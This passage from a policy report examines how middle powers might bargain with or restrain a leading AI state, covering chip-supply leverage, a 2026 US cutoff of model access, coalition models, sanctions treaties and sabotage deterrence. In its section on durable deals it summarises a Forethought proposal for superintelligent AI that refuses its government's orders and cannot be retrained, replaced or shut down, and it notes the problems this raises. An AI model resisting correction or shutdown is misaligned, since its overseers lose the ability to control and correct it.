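|---|---|---|---|
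| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan | Ten years or more for the most advanced | Yes, and it badly wants them |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Several years | Yes |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Canada, Norway, Gulf states | 18 to 24 months for a large site | Yes, unless US controls prevent it |
| Industrial data and robotics | Germany, Japan, South Korea | Years, depending on the industry | Partly, since it has strong industries of its own |
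| Markets | EU, Japan, India | No full substitute | Yes, by selling its own models there |
| Military bases | Japan, South Korea, Germany, Qatar | Years, and some locations have no substitute | Rarely, but it would gain if US forces left |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it took about two decades to develop them. It also sells less advanced machines to China, which accounts for around a fifth of its revenue (Reiners, 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). If the Netherlands refused to supply the United States and its chipmakers, the effect would be slow, because their existing machines would keep running. If new machines let chip output grow by 30% a year, a one-year embargo would leave output 23% lower than without one. Refusing to service existing machines would hurt sooner. But ASML gets its light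 sources from California, so the United States could stop ASML's production in turn.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* concludes that the United States could not secure its AI supply chain without Taiwan's cooperation. Yet Taiwan depends on the United States for protection against China, so it can hardly threaten to change sides.

Europe also makes much of the power and network equipment that AI data centers rely on. CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI’s Plumbing* cites turbines, transformers and switchgear from Siemens, ABB and Schneider Electric, and three European companies that hold 65% of the submarine cable market. But a large market share gives a country leverage only if other producers can't expand and its own companies don't compete for the same orders, so the paper overstates Europe's position when it concludes that no country can lead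 in AI without Europe.

Sites for data centres are valuable because data centres are hard to build in the United States. Huxiu's *AI时代的“霍尔木兹海峡”* (2026), a Chinese summary of work by Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists American shortages of electricity, water and skilled labour. Much of Europe is poorly placed to offer sites. Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* puts European energy costs at two to three times the American level and describes planning processes that make building almost impossible. Leicht thinks a country that could provide a gigawatt within one or two years would have a good basis for a deal.

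European industry is a stronger asset. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Europe’s Historic Second Chance*, EU manufacturing adds €2.5 trillion in value and uses 219 industrial robots per 10,000 employees. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also describes industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, but warns that China is already formidable in robotics. It recommends focusing on fields such as health care, transport and security, where buyers care more about control and reliability than about cost.

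Middle powers have some leverage as markets because AI companies lose revenue when they lose customers. But European businesses so far make little use of AI. In a late-2025 European Central Bank survey of 5,000 firms, which Patterson cites, only 7% used AI extensively and 27% did not use it at all. Heavier use would make a cut-off more expensive for both the AI companies and their customers.

Military bases are valuable mainly for their location. A host could raise the leader's costs by closing one, but most hosts also rely on the leader for their defence, so they would give up protection by carrying out the threat.

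Middle powers could also sell services to both rivals. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests that they could evaluate AI systems independently and help verify agreements as neutral parties. These services are worth something only if the rivals want an agreement.

### The case for selling support

A post by the research group Forethought makes the most direct case for bargaining. It predicts that US companies will develop superintelligence and says the United States could then produce something like 99% of the world's output. But it also says China could develop superintelligence first, or win the industrial race that follows, so the United States needs help from countries such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The post argues that these countries should give that help in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology, and that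 they should bargain now because their support will be worth less as the leader grows.

Forethought recognises that the United States has little reason to offer anything for support it will get anyway. Forethought therefore proposes that middle powers have a credible plan to turn to China if the United States denies them access. In the extreme case, they would sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

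In the bidding example, a third power that strongly disliked the second power got almost nothing from the leader. The same reasoning applies to Japan and Taiwan, which have good reasons to fear a stronger China. A Dutch threat to sell China a few more machines would be easier to believe than a Japanese threat to change sides.

Forethought also explains why access alone might be enough. AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, physical labour, expertise and established businesses, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete, they may have to leave much of the gain to their customers. The argument depends on continued competition, so it would be weakened if one company became dominant or a government controlled them all.

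Leicht is more concerned that middle powers will sell their best assets too early. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagines an investor offering a few billion dollars for a factory that its owner thinks is worth a few hundred million. The owner would be delighted, but the factory might have secured the country's place in an AI economy for decades. He wants governments to screen such purchases, and cites Prometheus, a company founded by Jeff Bezos, as an example of a buyer with this strategy. *The Awareness Gap*, also by Leicht, attributes the wider problem to middle powers' failure to grasp how fast AI is improving.

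Refusing to sell isn't enough if the leader can build a better factory at home. Leicht therefore recommends modular production lines with many sensors, workers who can quickly adjust to an AI system's suggestions, and rules that let data flow back to the developers. But middle powers that want to keep their leverage should be more careful with data than with machines, because a leader that has learned how a factory works may not need to learn it again, while a lithography machine needs service and spare parts every year.

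Leicht suggests that countries without factories or a chip industry to offer could trade computing capacity for access. A middle power would host data centres, and the AI company would promise to release its models there on the same terms as in the United States. He would have countries make these deals with companies rather than with the US government, which might bring in unrelated demands, as it did in December 2025 when it brought up food standards in negotiations over a technology deal with the UK. Companies with large investments abroad would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on those countries.

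Companies can back out as well. OpenAI retreated from its part of the British plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A government can also forbid a company to keep its promise. Leicht accepts that his proposal mainly protects ordinary commercial access and that access to the most dangerous systems would need separate security agreements.

Not everyone thinks supply-chain leverage should be the main aim. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That would make them richer but also more dependent on continued access.

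### Four strategies and four futures

The London think tank Chatham House published a broader set of options in February 2026. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI powers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several sources.

Specialising makes a country harder to replace, as ASML has done for the Netherlands. Sharing sovereignty can stop countries from competing to sell the same thing. Hedging lets a country change suppliers later, though it takes expertise and may annoy both powers. Japan hedges by investing in Japanese-language models while using American chips and cloud services.

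Once a country aligns with an AI leader, it can no longer threaten to leave, so it should get as much as it can beforehand. The United Arab Emirates offered capital and energy, became the first foreign partner in the US data-centre programme Stargate, and gained access to advanced technology. But Leicht thinks the UAE was in a weak position, because it was difficult to persuade the United States to export chips at all.

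The best strategy depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), distinguishes four scenarios by the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or freely available ones. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation, based on the bargaining models.

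| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Middle powers' bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | They badly need access. Owners of chip inputs can demand a lot, but only for a short time. Others have little to offer. |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | They still need access, but have time to negotiate security rules and build new assets. |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | They can get good AI from several suppliers, so a cut-off is less of a threat. Falling behind in using it is the greater danger. |
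| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Neither AI power can charge much for access, and middle powers have less need to trade political support for it. |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, US companies stop others from copying their models, and the government restricts the strongest systems for security reasons. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that countries find a place in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. They think such leverage is useful in almost every future and most useful in the most dangerous ones. However, a position like ASML's takes far longer to build than a data centre.

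### What happened when the United States cut off access

In 2026, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, then its most advanced model. Winter-Levy and colleagues recount that less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. The government also appeared to pressure OpenAI into limiting the release of GPT-5.6, then lifted that restriction too.

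Allies learned from the order that they could lose access within days, whatever an AI company had promised them. The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a report in *Wired* that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom had helped prompt the order, because US officials alleged that the South Korean company had ties to China. Leicht expects access to the most sensitive systems to depend on security standards that cover such ties. A country that hedges between the US and China might then lose the best American models for that reason alone.

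Leicht nevertheless called the episode a "red herring" for the debate over equal access. When he spoke on 19 June, nobody could use Fable, including customers in the United States. If the leader can't cut off foreigners without also cutting off its own companies, a long restriction will hurt the leader too. But Anthropic and the government could learn to block only foreigners, and the next order might then leave American customers unaffected.

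The speed of the order shows how unequal the two sides' threats are. An AI company can switch off a model in hours, while an embargo on new chip-making machines would take months or years to have much effect. Leicht says cutting off a middle power would hurt the United States much less than the middle power could hurt it in return. He also thinks the United States would be more willing to deny chips to Europe than to China, because China would respond by building its own chips and Europe could not do so within five years.

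Such dependence can matter in war. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes a Ukrainian sea drone attack on Russian ships in Crimea in 2022. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate Starlink in that area.

The June order probably also reduced US influence somewhat, because a leader that uses its leverage over access gives its customers a reason to rely on it less. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes the brief shutoff as a cause of Europe's growing desire for AI it controls itself.

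### Is this leverage or vassalage?

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects the idea that Europe can gain leverage by combining its factories with American models. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) responds to *Alliance Engine*, an essay in which Leicht argued that allies could gain a share of AI-driven growth in return for manufacturing capacity. Caffarra argues that whoever controls the models and computing power would take most of the value, and that Europe would only be moving its dependence from the cloud into the factory. She also objects to the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant.

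Her November article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), explains that the side with the better alternatives gets most of the gains, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable. A company that has integrated one AI model into its operations has no good alternative left, so the supplier can demand new terms. She compares this to app stores, where there are two stores and two million apps, and the app makers have little say.

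A simple example partly supports her. Suppose a factory produces 100 a year with a frontier model and 70 with a free one. If it splits the gain evenly with the AI company, the factory keeps 85. Suppose also that once the factory has reorganised around the frontier model, it could produce only 30 without it. If the company then insists on new terms and they again split the gain evenly, the factory keeps 65, less than the 70 it would have had with the free model from the start. The deal makes sense for the factory only if the original terms are at least 25% likely to hold.

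The factory can protect itself by keeping a backup system. If it could still produce 50 without the frontier model, it would keep 75 after a renegotiation. Competition between AI companies would also help if the factory could switch between them.

The result changes if the free model is much worse and would let the factory produce only 20. The factory would then keep 60 under the original deal, and 50 even if it later had no alternative. It would be dependent, but much richer than without the deal. So the disagreement between Caffarra and Leicht depends largely on the frontier premium. Caffarra thinks freely available models, especially Chinese ones, have significantly narrowed the gap. Leicht expects it to widen, because the leading companies have more computing power, use their best models to build better ones, and can hide more of what they are doing.

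The best Chinese models are only months behind, which supports Caffarra's case for most industrial uses today. Her case would be much weaker in Chokepoint World. Even there, her point about contracts would hold, and a country that grew richer through its dependence could still lose its political independence. Leicht shares that fear, warning that a much weaker Europe could do little if the United States wanted its land or resources.

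### Sellers who undercut each other

After the June order, Judith Dada wrote in *The Economist* that middle powers could secure access to US models by combining what they have to offer. According to guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, her list included Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British talent, each of which she thought was fragile alone. Guywj replies that such a coalition would be politically difficult and that the United States might pick off its members one by one.

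Middle powers weaken each other's bargaining position when they sell the same thing. Canada, Norway and the Gulf states can all host data centres, so each has to worry that another will ask for less in return.

A chipmaker needs both lithography machines and memory. Suppose the leader's chips are worth 90 with both inputs and nothing if either is missing. The Shapley value gives 30 each to the leader and the two suppliers. If the suppliers merged into one bargaining bloc, their combined share would fall from 60 to 45. Countries that control different chokepoints therefore don't need a bloc to get a good price, but they may need one to withstand pressure, because the leader can threaten a single country with tariffs or a loss of protection.

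Middle powers have a poor record of helping each other in this way. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* notes that most US allies stayed silent when the Trump administration imposed 50% tariffs on Brazil. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that the United States has more leverage when it negotiates with countries separately. Leicht expects the UK, Japan and South Korea to be reluctant to join Europe in a common project because they still like their own relationships with the United States. This reluctance is a serious obstacle to joint bargaining and to an allied frontier model, which he estimates would cost $500 billion.

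### Are the two AI powers bidding?

The main American arrangement is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as an attempt to build a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the UK signed its declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, and Qatar and the UAE soon followed, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). By June 2026, it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

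Members of Pax Silica get some practical benefits. The National (2026) reported plans for a "Pax Pass" that would speed up their shipments of AI goods through Panama. But Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and centred on the United States, and a non-binding declaration can't guarantee access to a model. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presented the agreement as an opportunity for European business and a way to strengthen supply chains. The Commission announced that it had signed on 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. That was an obvious time to withhold the signature if the EU had wanted to use it to bargain over access.

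Ten members went further in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how the United States will pay for them.

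These sums are small compared with what the United States wants some partners to give up. China accounts for several billion euros of ASML's yearly revenue. Reiners explains that the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would in effect ban ASML, under threat of sanctions, from selling new machines to China or servicing those already there. The bill's prospects improved in November after revelations about smuggled Nvidia chips, though President Trump could still enforce it leniently.

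China uses threats as well. When it restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to US trade measures, European companies also suffered. Reiners expects that China would readily punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if ASML stopped servicing Chinese machines.

In the running example at a = 3, the third power can get 0.51 from the bidding. If the leader can impose a loss of 0.20 on it for joining the second power, the leader needs to offer only 0.31, and the leader's share rises from 0.35 to 0.55. If the second power can impose the same loss for joining the leader, the leader must again offer 0.51, but the third power loses 0.20 whichever side it takes. The third power would do better to stay neutral, if both rivals would tolerate that.

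China's most attractive offer is its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China can't use them to reward countries for taking its side, because it doesn't reserve them for supporters, but they do give American companies' customers an alternative. Reiners points out that the EU benefits from this competition and does not share the American interest in undermining China's AI industry. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacks the declaration as an "exclusive small circle", which is a complaint rather than a counter-offer.

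The United States and China are therefore competing for customers more than for allies. The US Commerce Department has also moved to block Chinese AI companies from using data centres abroad, which would leave host countries with fewer possible customers.

Clearer evidence of bidding would be a binding promise of model access in return for chip supplies, or better American terms for a country that had begun talks with China. *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (Boekestijn, 2026) proposes that Europe stop supplying ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to advanced US models, and that it talk to China if this fails. So far this is a commentator's proposal, not European policy.

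### Which payments would last?

A middle power that expects to lose leverage should prefer assets it controls, such as chips and factories, over access that the leader can switch off. A copy of an AI model stored on the middle power's own computers would also be fairly safe.

But a copied model soon becomes outdated. Suppose it loses half its value each year. Over ten years, it is worth about as much as two years of guaranteed access to the latest model. Access with a 10% chance each year of ending for good is worth about 6.5 years of guaranteed access, so it is the better payment if the leader is fairly reliable. The copy is better only if the yearly risk of a cut-off is above 50%. However, that risk may be low while the leader still needs its partner and much higher afterwards, which would make the copy a better choice than it is in these estimates.

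Shares in AI companies should become more valuable as the leader grows. Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models. The shares would give them part of the gains even if the companies later broke that promise. However, the companies are under US jurisdiction, and a government willing to cut off an ally's access might also freeze that ally's shares.

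Forethought has two more radical proposals for making a deal last. The first is to give allies a way to destroy US data centres if the United States withdraws access. This could strongly deter the United States from breaking its promise, but would require it to accept a permanent weakness in its most important industry. In a crisis, it might also attack first to remove the threat, or find a secret way to disable it.

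The other proposal is to build superintelligent AI that refuses to help the United States attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. If it worked, it would protect them however weak they became. But Forethought acknowledges that the US government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or shut it down, which would mean permanently giving it a great deal of political and military power. Other countries would also have to verify that this protection would hold. Inspecting the AI's training would not be enough, and the post compares the task to predicting who would win a civil war.

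Middle powers could ask for weaker protections now, such as the right to see the rules that the US government's AI systems follow and a requirement that military AI obey international law. A later government could reverse these protections, but they would still give allies some warning, which is most useful while the allies have chips or machines they can withhold.

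## Could other powers combine to hold back an AI leader?

When a middle power sells to the leader, the leader usually stays ahead. States that want to limit its lead could instead build a competing AI model together, agree to punish any state that tries to build superintelligence, or back the leader's strongest rival.

### Building a rival model together

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. His ideal group is the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, though he would expect it to start with Canada and as much of Europe as would join. The project would run like a private AI company, and member governments would stay out of technical decisions. It would hire leading engineers from American firms and give them roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips.

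He expects the bill to grow by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so two years of negotiation would raise it to about $900 billion.

Even the lower figure comes to $125 billion a year, while five US companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, according to Brookings. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because those companies are also building for cloud customers whose work is unrelated to frontier models. Brookings also cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States as in China. The Chinese figure leaves out much state funding, but China's best models are only months behind, so a coalition might get close to the frontier without matching American spending.

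US allies may not be able to follow China's route, however. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models on a large scale, which Beijing denies. If such extraction explains much of China's success, allies that still wanted American chips could hardly do the same.

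In the running example, suppose a successful project raised the third power from 20 units to 30, while the leader stayed at 45 and the second power at 35. At a = 3, the third power's chance of beating the other two together would rise only from 0.02 to 0.05, but its swing value would rise from 0.51 to 0.66. This suggests that a joint model would do little to help the bloc stand alone but would make it a much more valuable partner. It would also make being cut off from American models less damaging.

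The plan's weakest point is that it relies on the United States, the country it is meant to provide independence from. The project would need Nvidia's chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and Washington could withhold both. It could also respond with tariffs or share less intelligence with Europe. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold its own lithography machines and memory until the United States agrees to share chips.

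Brookings advises against using those supplies to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint without threats. That seems reasonable while the chips keep arriving, but if Washington stopped them, the coalition would have to either threaten to withhold those supplies or give up the project.

Finance ministries are another obstacle. The project has no obvious business case, so Leicht would present it as a strategic asset, like a warplane, which nobody expects to earn its money back. He doubts any finance ministry would currently agree, and he thinks the project probably won't happen.

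Guywj suggests that middle powers first pool the supplies they control and bargain for access to American models. If this works, it saves them $500 billion. If the coalition falls apart, its members will have found that out at little expense. But if Leicht is right about delay, a failed attempt lasting a year would add $200 billion to the cost of the model.

Brookings proposes a more modest goal, with middle powers sharing computing, research and some training runs to build AI for fields where control matters more than cost, such as power grids and ports. It thinks even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

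Governments may find it easier to help as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 1% of that to the coalition's products would create €20 billion of annual demand, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). Companies could borrow against such orders, as Airbus did against its first sales. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but little capital and no single body responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

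A coalition like this would face strong Chinese competition, since China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. It would also remain exposed to American pressure. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers the best place to start, has investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, all of which would be subject to US jurisdiction. That is less than 1% of the number of chips in Leicht's plan.

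### Punishing anyone who builds superintelligence

A coalition could also try to stop every state, including its own members, from building superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty to do this that could begin without the United States or China.

The paper argues against what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its independence after winning the race. This works only if the superpower keeps control of the superintelligence and then chooses to be generous, and the ally has little influence over either. If the ally thinks the superpower is 80% likely to keep control and, having kept it, 60% likely to be generous, it should put the chance of a good result at 48%.

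The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would accept inspections and limits on their own AI research, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. If a state pursued more dangerous research outside the inspection system, members would move together through a fixed series of penalties:

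1. tighter export controls
2. sanctions on particular targets
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, the treaty would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and allow members to use force in self-defence.

Acting together matters because a superpower could easily punish a country that imposed sanctions alone. By announcing the penalties in advance, the countries also let the superpower know which steps would trigger them.

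The population requirement may be harder to meet. By rough current figures, the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's output but have less than 10% of its people. To meet it, they would need India to join, or several countries as populous as Indonesia.

According to the paper, membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, until even a superpower would rather join than face isolation. But the early stages look difficult. If the United States and China responded with equal restrictions, a country choosing between their combined market and the coalition's would have a commercial reason to join only once the coalition's was larger. The two superpowers together produce a little over 40% of world output, so a coalition with 20% would be well short of that.

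Sanctions may also be too weak once a superpower believes it is close to building superintelligence. Suppose an embargo would permanently cut its income by a tenth, while superintelligence would double its income. A superpower that ignored every other danger would keep going despite the embargo if it thought its chance of success was more than 10%. The paper notes this problem and concludes that economic pressure might be enough if the coalition forms early, but that a late coalition would probably need more extreme measures.

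A coalition has better prospects if the superpower also fears losing control of its own AI, because the superpower then already has some reason to hold back. Even if sanctions did not change its mind, they could slow its AI work by denying it chips and machines.

One objection to the proposal is that middle powers might find it easier to build weapons of mass destruction than to coordinate. A country could build nuclear weapons and a "fail-deadly" system, which retaliates unless someone stops it, without giving up any sovereignty to a coalition. This might deter an invasion, but it wouldn't stop the country from losing access to AI or falling behind economically. France and Britain already have nuclear weapons and still worry about both. A superintelligent rival might also find a way to stop the weapons from working. The objection still matters because frightened governments could choose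 this course even if it served them badly.

Others want middle powers to lead by less forceful means. In NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Alex Capri argues that the superpowers have put their own technological interests ahead of cooperation on safety. He thinks a group of middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere should therefore build an international safety framework, working closely with Silicon Valley. Such a framework would be easier to start than a sanctions treaty, but a superpower could ignore it without serious consequences.

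### Would more saboteurs make a stronger deterrent?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how states could hold back a leader through sabotage instead of sanctions. They argue that a state will not let a rival come close to superintelligence if it expects the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI. The threatened state could corrupt the rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing ahead. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists to some degree because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage.

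Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must therefore judge from incomplete evidence how close the rival is. It must also be willing to attack a country that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and make their projects easier to inspect.

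Their main concern is rivalry between the strongest states, but middle powers with good hackers could make the same threat. The table gives this report's own illustrations of what happens as more states become capable of sabotage. The first column of results assumes that each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success. The second assumes that sabotage always works, and that each state would gain twice as much from stopping the project as the state that acts would lose from retaliation. The third assumes that each state has a 2% chance each year of attacking a harmless project by mistake.

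| States able to sabotage | Chance of success if all of them try | Chance that nobody acts because each relies on the others | Chance of a mistaken attack within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

More saboteurs make the leader's project more vulnerable if all of them are willing to act. But each state would prefer that another carry out the sabotage and suffer the retaliation, which game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, a single capable state would certainly act, but with five, each acts 16% of the time and there is a 42% chance that none does. Having more potential saboteurs also makes mistaken attacks more likely, and any such attack could start a war.

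Coordination could reduce both problems. Suppose five states share the harm from any retaliation and act only if at least three of them independently conclude that a project is dangerous. The chance of a mistaken attack within ten years would then fall below 0.1%. If each state has a 70% chance of recognising a real danger, the group would recognise it 84% of the time. A group that votes could therefore be more reliable and safer than one state acting alone, whereas additional saboteurs who don't coordinate mostly add risk.

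These figures make the group look more effective than it is, for two reasons. Allies often rely on the same intelligence, so they may all make the same mistake. They also need time to consult each other, and they might not have enough if AI is speeding up the leader's project.

### Siding with China

A coalition that includes China would start with far more AI capability than middle powers have on their own. Forethought argued that US allies should be ready to turn to China if the US denies them access to frontier AI. How attractive this option is depends on what China can offer them.

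Besides its open-weight models, China offers investment and a voice in setting rules. In July 2026, it launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by AsiaOne, says Beijing has to court other countries because it is still building a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. He thinks this gives power to "swing countries".

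China has less to offer in chips. Zhang (2026) notes that China still depends on foreign lithography machines and trails Taiwan and South Korea in making the most advanced semiconductors. If an American ally changed sides and lost its supply of American-designed processors, it could not expect China to replace them all.

Trust is also a problem. Brookings expects that many regulators, security services and insurers would reject a Chinese controller in a power grid or hospital at any price. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be strengthening a neighbour they fear. Most European governments rely on American protection against Russia, which has joined the Chinese-led organisation.

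A third power that arms the second also risks strengthening it too much. Suppose Dutch and Japanese machines raised the second power in the running example from 35 units to 45, level with the leader. At a = 3, the third power's swing value would barely change, falling from 0.51 to 0.50. If the machines raised the second power to 60 units, the third power's swing value would fall to 0.41, and it would face a new leader that it had helped to create. The suppliers could refuse to service the machines, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned from them.

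So for most US allies, China is more useful as an alternative supplier than as an ally. Countries with weaker ties to the US are freer to deal with both the US and China.

### The blocs in late 2026

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join the US-led Pax Silica, and three weeks later attended a ceremony in Shanghai where Kazakhstan became a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity. AsiaOne reports that Kazakhstan signed an investment deal involving Nvidia worth up to $10 billion earlier in the year, and Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

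Saudi Arabia also gets AI technology from both China and the United States. In September, its AI company Humain introduced a platform built on an open Chinese model, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Singapore, where Anthropic is opening an office, says it is considering joining the Chinese-led organisation.

The United States has started to object to this. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which Brookings describes in detail. According to the draft, a country that signs the Pax Silica declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But by October the department was saying publicly that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in initiatives that advance a competing vision for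 AI.

In the bidding example, a neutral third power could collect payments from both rivals. Demands for exclusivity are meant to prevent this. Brookings notes that the draft never mentions China and that its wording could also cover an independent project among US allies. Washington's treatment of Kazakhstan will show how strictly it intends to apply the rule. If Kazakhstan keeps its place in both groups, other countries will conclude that they can too.

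Two separate blocs would also be expensive for everyone else. Zhang warns that companies in countries such as Australia may have to follow two sets of technical standards and rules, and run two kinds of software.

US allies have meanwhile begun some joint work. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February to build their own capabilities and reduce strategic dependencies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). German minister Wildberger told the news site The Logic that neither Canada nor Europe is large enough to compete alone. He pointed to a partnership in which the German software company SAP and Canada's Cohere sell AI models to businesses.

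The largest step so far came on 30 October, when Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future at their summit in Montréal. They hope other like-minded countries will join. Canada is also to become the EU's first associate member, although the two sides will settle what this means over the coming months, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). In their *Joint Statement* (2026), they promise to work together on the cloud services, computing, data and models that AI needs.

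The most concrete result for AI was Canada joining EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and runs shared supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) says members can use its machines and take part in its research projects. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) lists 14 supercomputers, 10 quantum computers and 19 "AI factories" in the network. The table compares these efforts with the spending needed to compete at the frontier.

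| Effort | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five US companies (Brookings) | More than $700 billion | 2026 alone |
| Allied frontier model (Leicht) | About $500 billion | Four years, if it ever starts |
| EU gigafactories (Brookings) | Up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money | First sites around mid-2028 |
| EuroHPC (TechSpot) | €8.2 billion in total | Already running |
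| Noetra, Japan (Brookings) | About 27,500 advanced chips | Main models around 2028 and 2030 |

Leicht told TechSpot that, while the United States is building gigawatt data centres, no amount of cooperation will help without "massive buildouts". The figures support his claim if the aim is to match American models. Shared supercomputers can still help researchers and small companies, and a group that has learned to run them together would find a larger project easier to organise.

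South Korea is supporting several competing national developers. It had eight models on a widely used list of notable AI systems for 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Britain has a Sovereign AI unit that invests in companies much as a venture capital fund does. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges it to help bring other middle powers together. But the US demand for exclusivity could deter Britain, Japan and South Korea from leading any project Washington would see as a rival to Pax Silica.

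### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Middle powers have leverage partly because the United States and China compete for their support. They could lose that leverage if the two made a deal instead. In the running example, the third power gets nothing if the two strongest states agree not to bid for its help, and almost certainly loses if they combine against it. In July 2025, Leicht warned in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* that once the United States and China decided on their path, they might leave other countries little room to choose their own.

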